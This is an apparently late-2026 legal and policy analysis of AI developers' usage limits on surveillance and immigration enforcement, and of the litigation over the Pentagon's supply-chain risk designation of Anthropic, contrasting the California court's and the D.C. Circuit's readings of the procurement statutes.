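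OMB's rules protect people less well against surveillance. People who are refused a benefit by letter know there is a decision to appeal, but they may never find out that an agency has mapped their movements. The rules mostly govern how an agency uses AI and seldom forbid a use, so an agency could still profile people with a system it had tested carefully. Agencies can waive individual safeguards, and OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems, which are covered by Trump's June memorandum. A president can also replace all of these rules without asking Congress.

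### Immigration enforcement

A limit worded for "Americans" can leave some people who live in the United States unprotected, most clearly in immigration enforcement. Suppose ICE wants a model to combine address records, phone locations and social media posts to find people it could deport from Chicago. The search would affect an engineer with a green card, a student on a visa, and a restaurant worker with no legal status.

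ICE can deport only noncitizens. But a contract that barred only surveillance of "Americans", as Anthropic's Pentagon terms did, would protect none of the three on an ordinary reading. A limit covering "U.S. persons" would protect the engineer but not the student or the worker.

The companies' general policies do better on this test. Anthropic's ban on tracking "a person" without consent covers all three. OpenAI's ban on monitoring "individuals" does too, but only if the monitoring is unauthorized, and ICE could say that immigration law authorizes it. ICE's own officers can sign the administrative warrants used to arrest people for deportation, so the authorization doesn't have to come from a judge.

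Anthropic's rule has a gap too. The policy quoted by Gizmodo also bans "determinations on criminal justice applications", but US law treats deportation and asylum cases as civil matters. An agency could therefore argue that the ban doesn't stop it from using Claude to recommend which asylum claims to reject.

Another problem with basing a limit on legal status is that an immigration agency may be using the model to find out people's status. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other groups warned that a model could infer status from the language people use, the money they send abroad, and the places they go. To find the restaurant worker, ICE would have to run the same analysis on the worker's neighbours, many of them citizens. A strict ban on surveillance of U.S. persons would block that search, but a ban on "deliberate" surveillance, like the one in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, might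 allow it, because ICE could call its analysis of the citizens incidental.

The civil rights groups also struggled with wording. They put this example under a heading about the risk of surveillance "to Americans", although immigrants are the people most at risk in it.

OpenAI's July principles also cover law enforcement, and their ban on "mass domestic surveillance" might protect everyone in Chicago from a citywide search. But OpenAI would have to decide whether the search was "mass" surveillance, and it could conclude that it wasn't, as Microsoft did about ICE's use of its cloud.

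Supporters of enforcement can object that Congress has made these people deportable, and that a software company shouldn't make the law harder to carry out. This objection is strongest when ICE is looking for a particular person whom a judge has ordered deported, and weaker when ICE wants to examine everyone in a city to see whom it might deport. A supplier could allow the first use of its model and forbid the second, which would protect the engineer, the student and the worker from the citywide search without anyone first checking their papers.

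## Whether a government may exclude a supplier over its limits

Nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Rita Lin, the judge who ruled for Anthropic in California, accepted that the Pentagon can choose any AI vendor it likes. The courts disagreed about whether the government may also label the company a risk, a label that affects its dealings with other customers.

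That difference determines how much a usage limit costs the developer that insists on it. A developer that loses one customer can weigh the lost revenue against the limit. A supply-chain risk designation extends the loss to sales to contractors, who have to remove the developer's model from their work for the Pentagon. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who thinks any president should be able to drop a supplier over its terms, still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket.

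### Four measures against Anthropic

At the meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave this account, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed. Hegseth then threatened that if Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by the deadline, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would imply the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

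Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired, and Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later. Emil Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk is dated March 2, after both posts. Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3, under two procurement statutes that the government had hardly ever used. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported case, from September 2025.

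| Measure | What it barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out | The California court found it unlawful |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | The government conceded that no statute allowed this, and the California court found it unlawful |
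| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | The California court set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Civilian agencies acted quickly on Trump's order. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its government-wide AI platform the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

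Those figures are Anthropic's own forecast. The full set of measures lasted only a month, because on March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the first three. The fourth stayed in force because Anthropic had to challenge it separately in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in that case concerns only the section 4713 notice.

### The California ruling on adversaries and retaliation

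Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The section covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" one of these systems. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms met this definition because they gave the company a veto over operations.

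Lin disagreed. She read the section as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

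By then the government had abandoned its most alarming claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed in sworn evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress required. It had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's six identical letters contained no such explanation. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to some kind of hearing before the government acted, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

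She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo was strong evidence for this. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased further when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't accept this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had never called them a security risk and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

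The timing proves less than Lin suggests. She stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei published his refusal, but Hegseth had set that date and threatened the designation before Amodei published anything about the meeting. Her better point is that the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the press had reported on the contract talks.

The government's later conduct also weakens its case. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use it. A government that wants a supplier's best product may still distrust the supplier, but it would have trouble arguing that only a complete ban would keep it safe.

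Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. His objection has some merit for future models, which Anthropic could train differently, but Anthropic's control over the models already in use existed only in its contract.

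Lin left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted. The Pentagon could have done that from the start. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasted the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" its design, integrity or operation. The National Law Review reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority of two, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks.

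On this reading, the supplier's motive does not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority still thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

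The majority also accepted that no measure short of exclusion would be enough. The Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, which would have been slow and uncertain. Anthropic complained that the label had branded it a threat. The judges were sceptical because the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion, and they reasoned that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have harmed its reputation just as much.

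They thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic told the court on June 4 that it had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration, three months after the exclusion began.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of its contract dispute with Anthropic rather than the company's advocacy. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. The judges had signalled this view in April in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), when they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department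 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) already identifies a refusal by Anthropic as the reason for the designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush nominated, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar acts of deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

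Henderson's reading fits the whole sentence better than the majority's. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every developer arranges its model's design by training it, so on that definition every AI supplier seems to qualify, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing. The text does support the majority in one respect, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "an adversary", and "extract data" needn't be malicious. But "any person" only settles who can pose a risk, and Henderson's argument is about what that person has to do.

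### How both rulings can stand

A week after Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). That is correct as far as the statutes go. A law about anyone who manipulates a product can cover a company that openly limits its product, even if a law about adversaries does not. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

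The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered much the same events, but Lin concluded that the government would not have acted without its hostility to Anthropic's speech, while the majority found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Both judgments can still operate because they concern separate orders and neither court has authority over the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit.

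For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies can buy it. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now get Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

The scope of the ban is less clear for contractors. It covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Contractors across the defence industry have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may remove them entirely because that is simpler than tracing each use. The surviving designation could therefore bring back part of the wider boycott that Lin found unlawful, even if no one orders it.

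### What the ruling means for refusals and filters

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to many companies besides Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, and a classifier that blocks a request affects how the product operates. According to the National Law Review, the government could go further and designate an online software provider because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can send out updates.

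To make the designation, the defence secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both, so these requirements may not restrain a secretary who wants to exclude a supplier.

A supplier's best protection is probably to write its technical controls into the contract. If the contract lets OpenAI block certain requests, the Pentagon would have more trouble claiming that a filter prevents authorized work. This protection is incomplete. Katsas referred to functions that the Pentagon "deems" authorized, which suggests that the Pentagon's own reading of the contract may be enough. The Pentagon's earlier acceptance of Anthropic's limits didn't protect the company either.

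The ruling also encourages suppliers to rely on contractual limits, which are weaker than limits trained into the model. A trained refusal carries more legal risk because, unlike a promise in a contract, it changes what the model does. Yet Jessica Tillipman thought technical controls might protect people best, and Trump's June memorandum already discourages them.

On the majority's reading, it makes no legal difference whom a refusal protects. Refusing to profile U.S. persons and refusing to profile anyone both count as manipulation of the model's design. In practice, the Pentagon could more easily present the broader refusal as a risk, because it would also block foreign intelligence work. A supplier that used technical means to protect a German citizen in Berlin would therefore be taking a larger chance than Anthropic did.

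### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* sets out the petition's four questions:

- Did the majority turn a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor"?
- Did Hegseth bypass the law's own requirements for notice and a chance to respond?
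- Does the ruling conflict with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process?
- Did the majority ignore "straightforward evidence" that the designation was retaliation for speech about AI safety?

The question of the statute's reach matters most to other companies, but the due process question may be the easiest for Anthropic to win. On August 18, in a case brought by the lidar maker Hesai, the same appeals court held that the government generally must notify a company and show it the unclassified evidence before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision nine days later and saw no principled way to distinguish Anthropic's situation. The majority in Anthropic's case found that any procedural shortfalls were harmless, because hearing from the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That argument is hard to reconcile with any hearing requirement,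 since an official who has already made up his mind could always use it.

A win on procedure alone would be modest. The Pentagon could give Anthropic notice, read its response and designate it again.

Anthropic told the court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek. That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that seems to cover every company that trains a model.

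The court had not ruled on the petition by early December. Morse predicted that it would rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a dissent by a Republican nominee on a question this broad probably improves Anthropic's chances.

### Other suppliers' bargaining power

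OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, Google's terms followed in April, and the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May. These dates don't show that the designation frightened the companies into accepting whatever the Pentagon wanted, because they fit other explanations equally well.

Hegseth claimed on February 24 that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If so, they may have been ready to accept his terms before he threatened anyone. Anthropic's departure also opened a market, which gave its rivals a commercial reason to sign. OpenAI's case is partial evidence against the view that his threats made rivals accept his terms, because the company obtained its stronger clause on U.S. persons on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the designation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial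 Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI still lists its three red lines for Pentagon work, though its disclosed clauses are narrower.

The evidence that companies were afraid is stronger than the evidence that they changed their terms. Trade associations told Lin that the measures had frozen partnerships and left contractors with no clear guidance, and that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Both groups wanted Anthropic to win, and neither identified a supplier that had given up a limit because of the designation. Draft contracts from before and after February 27 would be much more informative, because they would show whether a company dropped a restriction it had asked for.

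The government's lawyer gave suppliers another reason to be careful when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

Anthropic still has some bargaining power. It was among the companies that met Trump administration officials on December 3 to discuss an accord on AI safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company with one of the world's best models and a valuation above $900 billion can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A small developer that sells mainly through defence contractors probably couldn't, so it would have to think much harder before insisting on any limit. Even without a designation, Trump's June memorandum lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against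 its policies.

### What would settle the matter

A decision by the full D.C. Circuit on the word "manipulate" would do the most to settle the law. If the court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence of subversion or deception before it could use section 4713. If it refused to rehear the case, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to take it. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit panel ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

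Congress could settle the statutory question faster by amending section 4713. It could require hostile intent, as section 3252 does, or exempt any restriction that a supplier discloses before the government signs. The exemption would still let the Pentagon exclude a company that hid a change in its model, the danger Michael described in his memo. A company that openly refused to help with surveillance, whether of Americans or people abroad, could still lose the Pentagon's business, but the Pentagon couldn't use the statute to make its contractors drop the company too.
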